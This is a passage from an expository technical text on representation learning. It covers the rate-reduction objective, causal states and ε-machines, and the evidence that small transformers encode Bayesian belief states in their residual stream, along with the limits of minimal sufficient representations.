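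ΔR = R(Z) − Σₖ (Nₖ/N) R(Zₖ)

Here Zₖ holds the features of the Nₖ images in class k. Larger features would always raise the score, so the method fixes their overall size.

Consider two equally common classes with four features per image and ε² = 0.1. In a collapsed representation, every image of a class has the same features, and the two classes point in perpendicular directions. In a varied one, each class spreads evenly over its own plane, and the planes are perpendicular:

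| Representation | R(Z), bits | Average rate within classes, bits | ΔR, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 4.39 | 2.68 | 1.71 |
| Varied | 6.92 | 4.39 | 2.53 |

Both representations separate the classes perfectly, but ΔR is higher for the varied one. Spreading out a class raises its own rate, which is subtracted in ΔR, but raises the overall rate by more. Buchanan and colleagues state the general result that, if there is enough room and the precision is high enough, the best representation gives each class its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, with as many dimensions as the class allows. At the lower precision of ε² = 1, ΔR in the example is slightly higher for the collapsed representation, at 0.42 bits compared with 0.41. *ReduNet* (2021) notes the contrast with neural collapse, which minimizes the rates within classes but leaves the overall rate too low.

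In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features of each class spread over about 10 to 12 dimensions under this objective, and far fewer under cross-entropy. Accuracy was about the same, at 94.0 percent with the new objective and 93.9 percent with cross-entropy. When half of the training labels were random, the new objective reached 84.3 percent and cross-entropy 60.3 percent. The new objective therefore retained more variety and was much more robust to wrong labels, but neither result shows whether the retained variety is useful for another task.

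The objective also does not specify which variety to keep. It depends on geometry, so an encoder could score well by spreading each class along directions that no later task needs. For training without labels, Buchanan and colleagues treat altered copies of one image as a class, so the choice of alterations again influences what the representation discards. They also propose requiring that a decoder can reconstruct x from z to within a set error. This protects later tasks more directly, but limits how much the representation can discard. In the three-bit example, a representation that allows exact reconstruction must contain all 3 bits.

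### Predicting everything that follows

For sequences, predicting the entire future from the past is a broad task that needs no labels. Two pasts are equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. The minimal sufficient summary of a past records only which group of equivalent pasts it belongs to. Computational mechanics, a field that studies how processes store information, calls these groups causal states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces the idea to work by Crutchfield and Young in 1989 and by Shalizi and Crutchfield in 2001. The states and the rules for moving between them form the process's ε-machine, which *Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost* (2026) describes as the provably memory-optimal predictive model.

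Suppose a sequence of bits never has two 1s in a row, and after a 0 the next bit is a fair coin flip. Given the last bit, earlier bits don't help predict the future, so there are only two causal states, however long the past is. The last bit is 0 two-thirds of the time, so the state contains 0.92 bits of information, but it provides only 0.25 bits about the future. The coin's head count has a similar gap between the information it contains and the information it provides.

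Many processes have hidden states that an observer can only infer. The observer's belief, a probability for each hidden state, is a sufficient summary of the past. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether a small transformer learns such beliefs. The researchers trained it to predict the next token of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. The three probabilities in a belief add up to one, so each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and the points from all possible sequences form a fractal.

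The researchers recorded the transformer's residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to. They looked for a linear projection that mapped each activation to the correct belief. In the final layer, they found a two-dimensional projection that closely reproduced the fractal. A closer match was associated with a lower prediction loss.

Later work has extended this result to other processes. According to *Beliefs in feedback*, transformers trained on constrained random walks first compute a sufficient statistic and then turn it into predictions, and different versions of the task share this statistic. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studied sequences whose tokens give evidence about a hidden cause. An ideal predictor only needs to track the log-odds of that cause, and the paper concludes that small transformers do so by a mechanism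 that works the same way in different contexts. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) shows how to divide the causal states of a large process into separate states for its parts, which would make those states easier to look for in networks.

These experiments are good evidence for sufficiency, at least in small networks and artificial processes, but not for minimality. A projection that reveals the belief shows that the belief is present, but not what the other directions encode. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that transformers with smooth activation functions almost surely give different prompts different activations, even when those prompts lead to the same causal state. To support the claim that a transformer retains only the causal state, researchers would need to train decoders to recover other facts about the past and find that they fail.

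Ordinary training does not guarantee a compact summary of the history either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a loss for predicting the network's own next hidden state, so that transformers learn belief states. The paper's definition requires only that a belief state be sufficient. The full history is also sufficient, so any compactness has to come from the training method.

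Learning to predict the future can filter out unpredictable distractions, but it keeps predictable ones. In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) found that in a toy system with highly variable distractors, models that predict future representations filtered out the distractors, while models that reconstruct observations did not. A causal state omits random flicker on a screen because the flicker doesn't help predict later frames. If a video has a clock in the corner, though, the causal state has to include the time, which helps predict later frames even if no user ever asks for it.

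### A poor choice of task or a fault in minimality

If the later tasks are known, losing n1 is a fault in the choice of task. If the task is defined as the pair (y, n1), the minimal sufficient representation is also (y, n1), which serves both purposes. The same argument applies to the flowers that contrastive codes describe badly and to the details that a captioning system omits. It works less well for unfamiliar inputs. The task can include detecting unfamiliar images, but a training set with only one kind of image contains no examples of them. The pretrained network helped because it had learned from a wider distribution.

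Each added task also reduces the information that a minimal sufficient representation can discard. If any property of the input might matter later, that representation is the whole input, up to relabeling, and minimality gives no guidance on what to discard. When the later tasks are partly known, there is a trade-off between keeping too much information and keeping too little. Keeping too much can be harmful, as the declines at large λ suggest, but a later user can still discard the excess. Recovering lost information requires the original data.

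Adding tasks does not solve the problem shown by the digits with a telltale pixel. The task was the right one, but during training the pixel and the shape of the digit each determined the label. A representation based on either could be minimal and sufficient, and minimality gave no reason to prefer the shape or to keep both as a safeguard. Including training images without the pixel would have made the shape necessary, but researchers would have had reason to include them only if they already suspected that the pixel might disappear.

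*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* points out a further gap. Causal states predict which histories an ideal model should treat alike, but not how a trained model will generalize to sequences it has never seen. For that, the paper looks to similarities between the states, which minimality does not specify.
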